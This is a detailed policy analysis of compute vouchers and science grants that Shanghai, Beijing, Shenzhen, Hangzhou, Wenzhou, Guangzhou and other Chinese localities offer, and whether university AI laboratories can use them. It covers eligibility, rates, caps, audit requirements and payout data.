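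The forms are a more practical problem. In the audit template, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委) addresses the applicant as a limited company and asks for its registered capital and three largest shareholders. In the sample wording, the auditor confirms that the applicant follows business accounting standards, whereas public universities follow government accounting rules. An auditor could probably adapt this wording, since the commission marks it as an example. Applicants also need a digital certificate with an electronic seal, and according to the instructions, they need a business licence to get one.

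A university might avoid some of these forms by asking its computing provider to apply. The commission lets providers submit applications for their customers through a city platform, and it says the company-style templates are for those who apply themselves. Before signing a contract, a university should ask both the provider and its district office, which makes the first check, whether they would accept this arrangement.

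The Jiangxi rules, which the provincial Development and Reform Commission (江西省发展改革委) helped to issue, name universities as eligible. Until Shanghai does the same or lists a university among its published recipients, a laboratory there can't count on the voucher in its budget, though it may receive one as a refund.

### Shanghai's rates and caps

The 2026 notice contains no rate or cap for the compute voucher. The city's 2025 measures were still in use in July 2026, when Zhangjiang cited them, so their 30% rate is the best available guide.

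New companies apply separately if they rent computing through the city's "large model ecosystem space", a hub for AI start-ups. The company that runs the hub recommends the applicant and the share of the computing bill that the city should pay. The application template is for companies based in the hub, so a university laboratory would have to set up a company before it could use this route.

Other Shanghai schemes do have published limits. The industry commission's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (上海市经济信息化委, July 2026) offers up to 40 million yuan for renting computing to develop or apply industrial models and agents. It gives no percentage and does not specify which organisations can apply. It also offers up to 5 million yuan for using another developer's model and up to 5 million for buying data, both for industrial purposes.

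Qingpu, a district in the west of the city, pays up to 30% of the cost of computing used for research and development, with a limit of 15 million yuan a year. *来不及解释了，快上车* (2026), a post by the district's official account, 绿色青浦, also describes the applicants as "units". But they apply through a section of the city's website for policies that benefit companies, so it is again unclear whether universities qualify. The October round covered only September's rent, and applicants had until 23 October to submit their bills.

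Shanghai's city commission planned four rounds in 2026. The first ran from 8 to 27 May, and later ones were to open in the first month of each quarter. A laboratory that misses a deadline should therefore have a shorter wait in Shanghai than in Beijing. It would need to ask the commission whether it will accept older bills in a later round.

### Logs and audits

Shanghai asks for the most detailed records. Applicants list the times of every computing job, the type and number of chips, the model size and the amount of data, with a separate table for each type of chip. They also bring the original electronic logs to the review, along with software for searching them.

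The log names in the commission's sample begin with "slurm", a program that many university clusters use to queue jobs. A laboratory that already uses Slurm would have most of the records, but one that rents a server and starts experiments by hand might not, and would find it hard to recreate them months later.

The commission uses the list both to calculate and to check the subsidy, so idle chips may reduce the payment. In its example, the developer uses about 88% of the time it rents. At 6 yuan per card-hour, which Hangzhou Dianzi University charges outside users, the whole rental would cost about 1.66 million yuan. A 30% subsidy would be about 498,000 yuan if it covered all the rented time, but about 440,000 yuan if it covered only the time used. Qingpu explicitly states that it pays only for computing used in research and development.

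The form suits training better than other kinds of research. An interpretability team may run a model thousands of times without training it, and would have to decide what to enter for the amount of data. Still, Shanghai subsidises the application of large models as well as their development, and its forms cover both. A project that tests an existing model therefore has a better chance of qualifying in Shanghai than in Shenzhen, if the commission accepts the university as an applicant.

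Applicants must also have an accounting firm carry out an audit. The auditor matches each month's rent with a contract, a bill from the provider and a bank receipt, and lists different chips and providers separately. For organisations in the regular value-added tax system, the approved amount excludes the tax. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委) also asks for a list of the core research team that shows who pays tax in Shanghai and who is a current employee. This could raise questions about visiting researchers and students.

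Yizhuang (北京经济技术开发区) appears to have tightened its checks in 2026. It relied on an expert review for the second half of 2025, then added an outside audit of successful applicants' financial records in the next round. Applicants must also supply their own audited accounts for the past two years. Applicants for Beijing's main voucher have to provide less technical detail than applicants for Shanghai's, and can submit screenshots from the provider's system as evidence of use.

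All three schemes pay only for AI computing, not for storage or networking. A laboratory should ask its provider to price the chips separately, because a combined price would make the claim harder to prove.

### Computing from other sources

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no Shanghai scheme that gives universities computing directly. The closest was 上海市数据局's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), a call for partners in the city's computing platforms. Any lawfully established organisation in the city could apply to supply computing or to use it. Suppliers had to be able to build and run computing infrastructure, but the data bureau set no minimum size. An organisation could choose only one role, so a university that offered its spare capacity could not also join as a user.

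The call closed on 15 June 2026. The bureau promised to introduce suppliers to users, and said that partners who met its conditions might get funding or other support, depending on their results. It gave no amounts, and users still had to rent their computing power.

Some universities in Beijing get computing for their members from companies or from their own centres. Tsinghua and a company run a voucher programme worth 30 million yuan over three years (魏, 2026, *北京多所高校提供免费“算力福利”，加速AI创新应用*). Students and staff can spend the vouchers on chip clusters as well as tokens, so they could in principle use them for training or interpretability.

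The allowance is small, at up to 1,000 yuan per person. The programme releases 10 million yuan a year, enough for 10,000 full allowances. At 6 yuan per card-hour, one full allowance would run an eight-card server for about 21 hours, which is enough for a pilot experiment or for fine-tuning a small model. Recipients do not have to find matching money or apply to the city.

Two other programmes that 魏 describes are mainly for using existing models. Peking University and Alibaba Cloud offer students and staff a free coding agent with a monthly allowance. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has opened free accounts for about 10,000 new students, who can use models and agents through the university's own computing centre.

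### One project under different schemes

The group in the Shenzhen example rents 16 A100s for a year for 840,960 yuan, and Shenzhen would pay up to half. Elsewhere the result depends on who signs the contract:

- A Beijing university would get nothing from the city's main voucher.
- A new-type research institute in Beijing could get up to half. The 2026 round covers 205 days, so an institute that used the chips throughout that period could claim about 236,000 yuan in that round.
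- A Shanghai university could get about 252,000 yuan at a rate of 30%, if the commission accepted it. It would still have to pay about 589,000 yuan itself. A university in Yizhuang would be in the same position, and would have to apply twice because each round covers half a year.
- A small technology company in Beijing that rented the chips from an open unit could use a voucher for 200,000 yuan, or about 210,000 if it belonged to a recognised incubator.

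The table gives the latest published terms for each scheme in 2026.

| Scheme | Who may buy | Who may sell | Maximum rate | Cap | Minimum spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing main voucher, research institutes | New-type AI research institutes; not universities | Unrelated providers that meet city standards | 50% | 30 million yuan | None stated |
| Beijing main voucher, large projects | Eligible companies and institutes; not universities | Same | 20% | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan in contracts |
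| Beijing main voucher, open source | Eligible companies and institutes; not universities | Same | 20% | 1 million yuan | None stated |
| Beijing main voucher, new models | Eligible companies and institutes; not universities | Same | 10% | 300,000 yuan | None stated |
| Beijing compute innovation voucher | Small technology companies; student teams unclear | Open units with at least 300 petaflops, including universities | 25% | 500,000 yuan a year in recognised incubators, otherwise 200,000 | None stated |
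| Yizhuang voucher | Companies, public institutions and social organisations, but a business licence is required | Unrelated providers | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | About 33,000 yuan, because the zone pays no sum below 10,000 |
| Shanghai city voucher | Units with independent civil liability; universities unclear | Unrelated providers with enough capacity | 30% under the 2025 measures | None stated in the 2026 notice | None stated |
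| Shanghai industrial AI subsidy | Not specified | Unrelated providers | None stated | 40 million yuan | None stated |
| Qingpu voucher | Units that rent computing for research and development; universities unclear | Unrelated providers | 30% | 15 million yuan a year | None stated |

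## What do Zhejiang and the rest of Guangdong offer universities?

Outside Shenzhen, universities in Zhejiang and Guangdong have few vouchers to apply for. In Zhejiang, Hangzhou has a large scheme, but it is for companies. Wenzhou, in the south of the province, names universities as eligible, but its voucher is small. Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, has drafted a voucher that might include universities, but no final version or application round had turned up by 5 December 2026.

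### Hangzhou

The city's industry bureau runs the Hangzhou voucher under measures that the general office of the city government (杭州市人民政府办公厅) issued in July 2024. They are valid until 31 December 2027 and raised the total for vouchers to 250 million yuan a year. A company can claim up to 8 million yuan a year, and the rate depends partly on the equipment it rents:

- Up to 30% for training, running or applying models on Chinese computing equipment.
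- Up to 30% for building agents or model services on a registered multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text.
- Up to 20% for using other equipment, which would include Nvidia chips.

The bureau can relax the limit for companies that develop multimodal foundation models. Companies must rent from data centres that fit the city's plans or from partners in its programme for matching users with suppliers. The measures set no minimum spend.

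The voucher clause mentions only companies. Elsewhere in the document, the city encourages companies to set up joint AI institutes with local universities, so its officials had universities in mind but still left them out of the clause.

Hangzhou's voucher covers inference as well as training, so for a team that tests existing models, it would be a better fit than Shenzhen's. A university can't claim it, but a company founded by its researchers could. If that company rented the 16 A100s in the Shenzhen example for 840,960 yuan, it could get back up to 168,192 yuan. If it spent the same amount on Chinese chips, it could get back 252,288 yuan. The team might first have to adapt its software, though, since a lot of research code is written for Nvidia chips.

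In June 2025 Hangzhou announced a four-year voucher programme worth 1 billion yuan, with combined subsidies of 60% for companies, according to *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025). This probably isn't extra money, because the programme averages 250 million yuan a year, the same amount the city set in 2024.

The 60% is harder to explain, because the 2024 measures pay at most 30%, and a company eligible for similar city and district subsidies gets only the more generous one. The city may have changed the rule in 2025, or it may be counting other kinds of help. No guide to a 2026 application round had turned up by 5 December, so a company should check with the bureau before budgeting for more than 30%.

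Cheaper computing could help universities even without a voucher. In a draft of its 2025 plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）（征求意见稿）*, Hangzhou aimed to become a low-cost area for computing by national standards. The city's target was 50 exaflops of AI computing by the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). In February 2026 officials set a new target of more than 70 exaflops, according to the news flash *Hangzhou* (2026). Whether the price of renting computing power falls will also depend on how fast demand grows.

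### Wenzhou and other cities in Zhejiang

The Wenzhou municipal government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) offers vouchers to companies, universities and research institutions. Wenzhou's districts generally pay up to 30% of the cost of a contract for 自主 ("self-reliant") computing, which usually means Chinese chips, and up to 10% for other computing. No organisation can get more than 500,000 yuan a year. At the maximum rates, a university would reach that limit with contracts worth about 1.67 million yuan for self-reliant computing, or 5 million yuan for other computing.

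For the 16 A100s, a Wenzhou university could recover about 84,000 yuan, a fifth of what Shenzhen would pay. With Chinese chips at the same price, it could recover about 252,000 yuan. Wenzhou's voucher has no stated minimum spend, so it is more practical than Shenzhen's for a laboratory that needs only a few chips. Each district sets the actual rate within these limits, so a university would need to ask its own district.

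Wenzhou's model voucher is also open to universities. It covers up to 30% of the cost of sending requests to another developer's model through a cloud platform, or of installing a private copy. That access is close to what a safety team needs to test a company's model. But the voucher is for organisations that apply models in particular fields, so a team that only looks for dangerous behaviour might not qualify.

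Jiaxing, between Hangzhou and Shanghai, offers companies computing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan a year each. The subsidy is part of the Jiaxing municipal government's package for one-person AI businesses, *嘉兴市支持人工智能OPC创新发展的若干措施（试行）* (2026). The package's computing clause does not mention universities.

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no voucher rules for Ningbo. The city is rich enough to pay for a scheme. Its economy ranked 11th among Chinese cities in 2025, according to *Ningbo Science and Technology Bureau promotes companies to integrate*, a news flash on the bureau's 2026 policies. A scheme may exist but be hard to find, especially if a district runs it.

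### Guangzhou's draft

Guangzhou proposes to issue up to 100 million yuan of vouchers a year, according to *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, an undated draft for public comment on the website of the city's industry bureau. Each recipient could use up to 3 million yuan of vouchers a year to rent AI computing from unrelated providers. The limit could rise to 10 million yuan for developers of multimodal foundation models or models for industries the city favours.

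The draft has no rate or minimum spend. It leaves the details to annual application guides and makes every payment subject to the year's budget.

The voucher would be open to "innovation entities of all kinds" (各类创新主体). Universities are not named, but Chinese officials often use this term for them as well as for companies. The science bureau would run the voucher jointly with the industry bureau and the development and reform commission, which is also a good sign for universities.

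The permitted uses are narrower. The city would pay for training and applying AI models for particular industries, so a laboratory that builds a medical model would have a stronger case than one that studies how a general-purpose model works internally. The voucher would not cover storage, networking or 安全 services. Here 安全 probably means the cybersecurity services that data centres sell along with their chips, not AI safety research.

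Guangzhou's draft proposed a city platform for sharing and allocating computing, and the city launched a similar platform on 3 April 2026, according to China Daily's *Guangzhou unveils first-of-its-kind computing platform* (2026). The launch doesn't mean the city has issued any vouchers. The draft also proposed up to 50 million yuan for a single large data-centre project, so two such projects could cost as much as a full year of vouchers.

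### Company vouchers in Baiyun and Zhuhai

Baiyun, a district of Guangzhou, announced its own voucher in April 2026. It covers 10% of computing costs for companies that spend more than 1 million yuan a year on training models, developing agents or labelling data, according to Baiyun District's *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026). One-person companies and other small start-ups get 15%. The annual cap is 10 million yuan. If it applies to each company separately, a larger company would reach it only by spending 100 million yuan on computing.

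Zhuhai proposed more generous terms in a March 2025 draft, *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施（征求意见稿）*. The city would provide up to 500 million yuan in total. It would pay up to 50% of a company's computing costs, or 60% for companies that had registered their algorithm or generative AI service with the authorities, with a cap of 10 million yuan per company per year. Companies that bought computing through the city's platform would get the subsidy without applying. The rates and cap are roughly the same as Shenzhen's, but only companies would be eligible, and the final version may differ from the draft.

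| Place | Status | Office in charge | Total budget | Maximum rate | Annual cap | Minimum spend | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | In force until the end of 2027 | Industry bureau | 250 million yuan a year | 30%, or 20% on non-Chinese equipment | 8 million yuan | Not stated | Not eligible |
| Wenzhou | In force, 2025 to 2027 | Data bureau and districts | Not stated | 30% on "self-reliant" computing, otherwise 10% | 500,000 yuan | Not stated | Named as eligible |
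| Jiaxing | Trial, from May 2026 | Industry and finance bureaus | Not stated | Not stated | 2 million yuan | Not stated | Not named; for companies |
| Guangzhou | Undated draft | Reform commission, industry bureau and science bureau | 100 million yuan a year | Not stated | 3 million yuan, or 10 million for some models | Not stated | Not named; possibly eligible |
| Baiyun | Announced April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 10%, or 15% for small start-ups | 10 million yuan | More than 1 million yuan a year | Not named; for companies |
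| Zhuhai | Draft, March 2025 | Not stated | 500 million yuan in all | 50%, or 60% with registration | 10 million yuan | Not stated | Not eligible |

### What do the provinces pay for?

As of 5 December 2026, we had found no voucher funded by either province. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says Zhejiang covers costs of up to 8 million yuan, but Hangzhou's scheme has the same limit, so the institute may have mistaken it for a provincial one.

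Zhejiang guides its cities, but it is unclear whether it refunds any of what they and their districts spend on vouchers. Wenzhou cites the Zhejiang Provincial People's Government's 2025 AI policy, *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence*, as a basis for its measures, but leaves its districts to pay for the vouchers. Hangzhou issued its voucher rules ten months before the provincial policy and splits the cost with its districts.

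Guangdong province funds AI projects in industry. For 2026, its industry department, 广东省工业和信息化厅, invited AI companies, research institutions and manufacturers to propose industrial models and agents. Applicants must be registered in the province and able to bear civil liability independently. Officials review the proposals, put them on a reserve list and rank them, so applicants compete for funding rather than getting a discount on rented compute. A university would need to ask whether it counts as a "research institution" (科研机构), and even if it does, a project on general AI safety would be a poor fit.

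Jiangxi runs its voucher at the provincial level. The Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (江西省发展改革委) and the province's industry department approve applications and claims, while the finance department manages the budget. Cities collect the applications and help pay out the money, and the province encourages cities that can afford it to add their own vouchers.

If Zhejiang or Guangdong adopted a voucher like Jiangxi's, a contract might qualify for both provincial and city money. Hangzhou's rule against combining similar subsidies covers those from the city and lower levels of government, but not the province. Guangzhou's draft bars combining its voucher with similar city subsidies and does not mention district or provincial ones. Some local governments already let companies combine subsidies from different levels, according to *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), a report in the news magazine 瞭望 on how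 cities use cheap computing to attract companies.

### Zhejiang University

Zhejiang University laboratories in Hangzhou had no city voucher to apply for in 2026. The university also has campuses in Ningbo and in Haining, which is part of Jiaxing, but we found no scheme in Ningbo, and Jiaxing's is for companies.

Wenzhou's voucher is unlikely to help the Hangzhou laboratories. The measures don't clearly exclude organisations outside Wenzhou, but Wenzhou's districts have little reason to pay for research in another city. A research institute in Wenzhou with its own legal registration would have a better chance, even if Zhejiang University helped set it up.

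Otherwise the laboratory could work with a company, which would sign the rental contract and claim the Hangzhou voucher. The university's researchers would use some of the computing for a joint project. The university and the company would need to agree beforehand on who controls the experiments and whether the university can publish the results, especially if the project tests the company's own model. A spin-off could also apply, but it would need revenue or investment to cover at least 70% of the rent.

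Local governments can support universities without offering them vouchers. Zhejiang's 2025 budget included 9.55 billion yuan for building up leading universities, according to the technology news site Laoyaoba, though that money was for all subjects, not just AI.

### Sun Yat-sen University

Sun Yat-sen University has campuses in Guangzhou, Zhuhai and Shenzhen, and a laboratory's chances of support depend on its campus. A laboratory in Guangzhou would have to wait for the city to adopt its draft and open a round of applications. Zhuhai's proposed voucher is only for companies.

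Shenzhen offers the best chance, since the city's science bureau (深圳市科技创新局) accepts universities and pays up to half the rent. The Shenzhen campus would have to qualify as a separate legal entity, and the full-time rule would prevent a professor based in Guangzhou who visits once a week from leading the project. A laboratory that had not applied by early December was probably too late for 2026, because contracts under the current scheme end on 31 December.

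The university also hosts the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou, which the city promises in its draft to upgrade. The university's researchers could find the centre useful for computing, but they probably couldn't use a Guangzhou voucher there, because the draft excludes rent paid to a related party. A laboratory that wanted the subsidy might have to rent from a commercial data centre instead, and should compare the price after the voucher with what the supercomputer centre charges.

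## How much has been paid out, and to whom?

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no total for compute voucher payments in Shenzhen, Beijing or Shanghai, and no list of recipients. The universities' share is therefore unknown, although the rules limit it. Universities get nothing directly from Beijing's main voucher or Hangzhou's, and in Shenzhen each can get at most 10 million yuan a year.

The published figures are amounts that governments have set aside: 600 million yuan in Shanghai, up to 500 million a year in Shenzhen and 100 million a year in the Yizhuang zone. Actual spending could be much lower.

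### Pools, vouchers issued and money redeemed

The pool is the amount a government announces for a scheme. The amount issued is the value of the vouchers it awards to applicants, and the amount redeemed is what it pays after they have used the computing.

The amount awarded and the amount paid can differ even for one project. For the Shenzhen university group with 16 A100s, the city could issue a voucher for 420,480 yuan but pay only 378,432 if the group used 90% of the hours. If the project fell through before it started, the city would pay nothing, but the voucher would still count as issued. Yizhuang refunds rent that companies have already paid, so its awards and payments should be about the same.

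Official wording makes planned and issued amounts easy to confuse. In its July 2025 measures, Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济信息化委) promised to "issue" (发放) 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, which a reader could mistake for the amount already given out.

*Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (GMT8 Press, 2026) attributes its figure to an investment conference in the city. The 2025 measures offer 1 billion yuan for compute, model and data vouchers together, so the figure probably includes all three. The measures also don't say that the money is annual. If the 600 million yuan for compute has to last several years, yearly spending will be much lower than reported.

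Shanghai's own measures cap the subsidy at 30% of the rent, or 100% for some newcomers in their first year. Tom's Hardware gives the cap as 80% and describes the 600 million yuan as the city's "investment".

### What the pools could pay for

The table shows how much rent each pool could support if every applicant got the highest ordinary rate, and how few applicants could use up the pool if each received the maximum.

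| Scheme | Announced pool | Rent it could support | Recipients at the cap who would use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan, period not stated | 2 billion yuan | No cap stated |
| Shenzhen | Up to 500 million yuan a year | 1 billion yuan | 50 |
| Hangzhou | 250 million yuan a year | About 833 million yuan | About 31 |
| Yizhuang | 100 million yuan a year | About 333 million yuan | 5 |

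Shenzhen's pool is large by academic standards. At 6 yuan per card-hour, 1 billion yuan would rent about 19,000 A100s for a year. Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development* confirms that the 500 million yuan is an annual maximum for training vouchers alone. Shenzhen Government Online repeated the figure in 2026, alongside 50 million yuan for data vouchers and 100 million for model vouchers. Neither source gives the amount spent.

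### Shenzhen's budget

The 2026 budget of Shenzhen's science bureau (深圳市科技创新局) has no separate line for training vouchers. The bureau plans to spend 9.92 billion yuan in total, including 9.1 billion from the research fund that pays for the vouchers. If it spent the full 500 million yuan on vouchers, that would be about 5.5% of the fund.

The vouchers most likely fall under a 2.84 billion yuan item for applied research and development. This item includes the city's older innovation vouchers, whose rules were a legal basis for the first training vouchers in 2024. But it also covers industrial research projects, international cooperation and support for young entrepreneurs, and the bureau does not give an amount for each.

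The accounting tables list 2.59 billion yuan for "key research and development programmes" and 250 million for "other applied research", which together equal the applied research item. If the training vouchers come under "other applied research", the bureau budgeted for at most half of the announced 500 million yuan. This is only a guess, since the vouchers could also come under "key research and development programmes".

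In its budget, the bureau classifies 9.84 billion yuan, over 99% of its spending, as "other subsidies to enterprises". The total includes basic research grants for universities and money for public laboratories, so the label doesn't mean that companies get nearly all of it.

A later performance review might not help much either. The bureau has to monitor its projects mid-year and assess them at year-end, but its published goals for the applied research item concern industrial technology and do not mention vouchers.

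The bureau's voucher payments for 2026 would be hard to compare with that year's pool even if it published them. In the first redemption round of 2026, the bureau accepted claims for work completed as early as 31 July 2024. Some of the money could therefore be for vouchers issued under the 2024 rules. Unredeemed vouchers also carry over from year to year, so adding up each year's quotas could count some of them twice.

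The bureau pays the data centre, so a list of payees might not name the universities or companies that used the computing. A list of voucher holders would be more useful. The bureau's procedure includes publishing proposed awards for comment, so such lists probably exist for past rounds, but searches found none. Yizhuang's information technology industry bureau also announces successful applicants on the zone's policy website. The application round for the first half of 2026 closed only on 20 September, so its results may be very recent.

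### A payout list from Shanghai

The only payout list found was for Shanghai's older innovation vouchers, which pay for research services rather than AI computing. The city's science and technology commission published it as *上海市2025年第三批科技创新券（仪器类）兑付清单*. It covers 215 orders worth 17.6 million yuan and lists the buyer, seller, service and payment for each.

Every buyer was a company. Universities appear only as sellers, in 16 of the orders:

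| University | Orders | Voucher payments, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| University of Shanghai for Science and Technology | 6 | 1,385,000 |
| East China Normal University | 3 | 735,000 |
| Shanghai Institute of Technology | 2 | 500,000 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 2 | 310,000 |
| Shanghai Dianji University | 1 | 280,000 |
| Shanghai University | 1 | 250,000 |
| Shanghai Ocean University | 1 | 50,000 |
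| **Total** | **16** | **3,510,000** |

Universities accounted for 7% of the orders but 20% of the money, because they tended to sell larger projects. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sold three more projects, worth about 649,000 yuan. Most of the other sellers were companies. The biggest was a subsidiary of the drug research contractor WuXi AppTec, whose orders drew about 3.6 million yuan in voucher payments, slightly more than all the universities' orders combined.

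Most of the services were for drug development and chip testing, but a few involved AI. East China Normal University, for example, built an AI platform for a retail business, with 240,000 yuan of support. The income from this work would not necessarily help the university's own AI research. None of the orders was described as renting AI chips.

The lack of university buyers is probably due more to the rules than to low demand. Beijing reserves its innovation vouchers for small companies and start-up teams, and Shanghai may do the same. The list is therefore a poor guide to Shenzhen's training vouchers, which universities can claim as buyers, but a better one to Beijing's new compute innovation voucher, where they can take part only as sellers.

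The list also suggests that vouchers can take years to be paid. The order numbers appear to begin with the order date. If so, most of the orders were from 2024 and 2025, but one was from November 2020, almost five years before the batch.

Payments varied widely, too. Twenty-two orders received exactly 300,000 yuan, which was probably the limit, and accounted for more than a third of the money. The median payment was about 29,000 yuan. A count of recipients would not show this variation, so a useful list for compute vouchers would need to include amounts.

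### Do large companies get most of the money?

In *当算力变成消费券*, a June 2026 article on the technology news site 钛媒体, 舒书 argued that compute subsidies were going to big companies while small teams could not apply. One example was Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, where applicants needed revenue of at least 5 million yuan in the previous year or at least 20 staff. That ruled out most teams of fewer than ten people.

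Jiang'an's thresholds may not be typical even of Wuhan. According to 舒书, the city's 100 million yuan voucher programme is open to universities, companies and individual founders in its communities for one-person AI businesses. A small team that Jiang'an turns away might still get help from the city.

Shenzhen and Yizhuang don't require applicants to have a minimum revenue or number of staff. In 2024, Shenzhen's science bureau gave smaller companies a higher limit than larger ones, but it dropped this advantage in 2025. The bureau's minimum spend still excludes some small users.

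Beijing's 2025 round fits the criticism best, although its thresholds were for spending and usage. The city's industry bureau (北京市经信局) set a minimum of 80 million yuan in computing spending for training large models and for platforms that sell access to them. These platforms also had to process at least a trillion tokens a day and serve more than 500 companies. General-purpose agents needed more than 50,000 daily users.

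To qualify, a platform had to handle a trillion tokens a day. Usage across China's public cloud services reached about 100 trillion a day at the end of 2025, according to industry figures cited by 舒书, so the threshold was roughly 1% of the total. Small developers could not have claimed the voucher, though some small companies may have benefited if the platforms passed on their savings. In 2026 the bureau dropped the minimum spend for all but large projects.

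On paper, Shanghai's policy is the most favourable to small companies. The industry commission's principle of subsidising "early and small" (补早补小) is the basis for covering up to all of a newcomer's rent. Innovative companies in the city's AI towns can also get vouchers worth up to 1 million yuan each, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The city's newer subsidy for industrial AI offers companies up to 40 million yuan (Yicai Global, 2026), four times the most that any applicant can get from Shenzhen in a year.

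Large companies could receive most of the money even where small ones can apply, because the vouchers cover a percentage of the rent up to a cap. In Shenzhen, a company with a 20 million yuan contract can get the maximum of 10 million yuan, as much as about 24 university groups renting 16 A100s each would get in total. The cap limits the very largest companies more, since one that spent 200 million yuan would recover only 5%. Yizhuang's cap is a weaker safeguard, because five companies that each spent about 67 million yuan could use up the whole pool.

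We found no official defence of the thresholds, but there is a reasonable case for them. Yizhuang's expert review and outside audit could cost more than the smallest subsidy it will pay, 10,000 yuan. A city that wants a competitive large model might also achieve little by dividing its money among hundreds of small projects.

Local growth targets are another reason to favour established companies. Jiang'an hopes to have more than 200 companies and 20 billion yuan of business in its token industry by 2028, and a company that already has staff and revenue is more likely to help meet those targets. But a company able to spend 80 million yuan on computing might well have done so without a subsidy. A small team or university laboratory is more likely to need the voucher to go ahead, so excluding it may save on administration but reduce how much extra research the city gets for its money.

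### How much could universities have received?

In Shenzhen, a university can receive at most 2% of the announced pool each year. Ten universities at that limit would receive 100 million yuan, a fifth of the pool, but each would have to rent 20 million yuan of computing. If each rented only 1 million yuan, the ten would receive at most 5 million yuan in total, or 1% of the pool. Without a list of voucher holders, there is no way to tell which total is closer to what universities have actually received.

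University procurement notices could narrow the range, because they might show which universities rented computing from approved data centres and at what price. But a rental notice would not prove that the university had applied for a voucher or that the city had paid its share.

A full list of recipients would also omit some academic use. A research institute in Beijing or a partner company in Hangzhou could include a professor's experiments in its claim, and the list would name only the institute or company. If a university claimed a voucher itself, the list might not name the laboratory that used it.

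## What other provincial and city money reaches university AI labs?

A university AI laboratory can apply for local science foundation grants, usually worth 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, and for city research programmes, which in Shenzhen pay up to 30 million yuan per project. Cities also help set up laboratories, and they back AI institutes that give some professors and doctoral students access to large computers. Unlike vouchers, grants can usually pay for people as well as computing, and some arrive before the work starts.

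### Local science foundations

A local science foundation is a smaller counterpart of the National Natural Science Foundation of China. It funds basic research across the sciences, so AI groups compete with chemists and doctors. The researcher writes a proposal, the university checks and submits it, and officials choose the winners after a review. The standard award is the "general project" (面上项目), which funds work on a question the researcher picks.

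For 2026, Shenzhen's science bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, planned to fund up to 1,500 general projects with up to 300,000 yuan each. It took online applications from 11 May to 10 June. The bureau publishes its proposed awards for comment and signs an agreement with each winner. It then pays the whole sum at the start of the project, which normally lasts three years.

Doctoral students can lead these projects if their supervisors agree and they don't reuse their thesis in the application. Beijing's foundation does not accept full-time postgraduates as applicants, but it has a scheme for senior undergraduates called "Qiyan" (启研), which Beijing Institute of Technology advertised to its students in April 2026.

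The office of Beijing's foundation, 北京市自然科学基金委员会办公室, opened applications for 2027 general projects in August 2026. Each is worth 200,000 yuan over three years. Researchers had until 9 September to apply, and their universities had until 14 September to check and submit the proposals. The same round included several other grants:

- 200,000 yuan over two years for young researchers.
- 1 million yuan over three years for young scientists who already have strong results and international partners.
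- Up to 1 million yuan for "non-consensus" projects, meaning original and risky ideas on which experts may disagree. Each needs a recommender, and applicants leave their names out of the text of the first proposal.
- 300,000 to 3 million yuan from joint funds with eight local areas, including Haidian and the Yizhuang zone, and one drug company.

The topic list for the joint funds includes a project with Chaoyang district on running multimodal models efficiently in offices. It is in the 300,000 yuan category.

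Shanghai's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会, STCSM) funded 1,006 foundation projects in 2025 with 231 million yuan. The 409 general projects received an average of 200,000 yuan each, and the 597 projects for young researchers received 250,000. According to STCSM's English-language *Call for Proposals* (2025), general projects began on 1 May, and the commission wanted original, interdisciplinary work.

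Shanghai also draws company money into basic research. In its "Explorer" programme, 22 companies help to fund projects on problems in their industries. The programme has put nearly 260 million yuan into more than 200 projects, an average of at most about 1.3 million each. If a charitable foundation for basic research supports a project, the commission adds half the foundation's contribution, so a university group given 1 million yuan by such a foundation could receive 1.5 million in total.

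Guangdong's provincial grants are smaller, at 100,000 yuan over three years, and the province limits how many proposals a university can submit. Under the 2026 guide to general projects, the limit is

applications allowed = grants won in 2023, 2024 and 2025 + 5 + bonus places.

A university earns bonus places, including 10 for each national key laboratory it leads and two for each provincial one. A university that won 60 grants in those three years and leads one national and two provincial key laboratories could submit 60 + 5 + 10 + 4 = 79 proposals, minus one for each project that failed its final review in 2024. Proposals in mathematics and physics don't count towards the limit.

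A new AI group may therefore have to win a contest inside its own university first. Most researchers who already lead a national foundation grant can't apply, though holders of national youth grants can. These rules help early-career researchers.

Zhejiang proposed 48 major projects for 2025, including several on AI at Zhejiang University. These AI projects cover generating images and other media, using different kinds of hardware for generative AI, and, in one case, the safety alignment of large models. The list gives the laboratory behind each project but not the size of the award, and no award figures had been found by 5 December 2026.

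A group that spent its whole grant on computing at 6 yuan per card-hour could rent about two A100s for a year with Guangdong's 100,000 yuan, or nearly six with Shenzhen's 300,000. In practice it would have less to spend on computing, because the university takes a share for overheads and the group has to pay students.

### City research programmes

City research programmes pay for applied work on topics officials choose in advance. The awards are much larger than foundation grants, but universities often need a company as a partner.

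Shenzhen's 2026 programme for key industries covers 12 fields, one of which is AI and robotics, and pays in advance. A university can lead a project only if at least one Shenzhen company joins, and it can lead no more than two applications a year. 深圳市科技创新局 took applications from 31 August to 9 October. The district reviews each proposal first. The city then arranges an expert review and a site visit, publishes the proposed winners and signs contracts.

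The partners must together put in at least as much of their own money as they request from the city. The leader's share of that money must also be at least as large as its share of the grant, and no partner can receive more of the grant than the leader does. Suppose a university and one company ask for 10 million yuan:

- If the university leads, it receives at least 5 million yuan and must find at least 5 million of its own.
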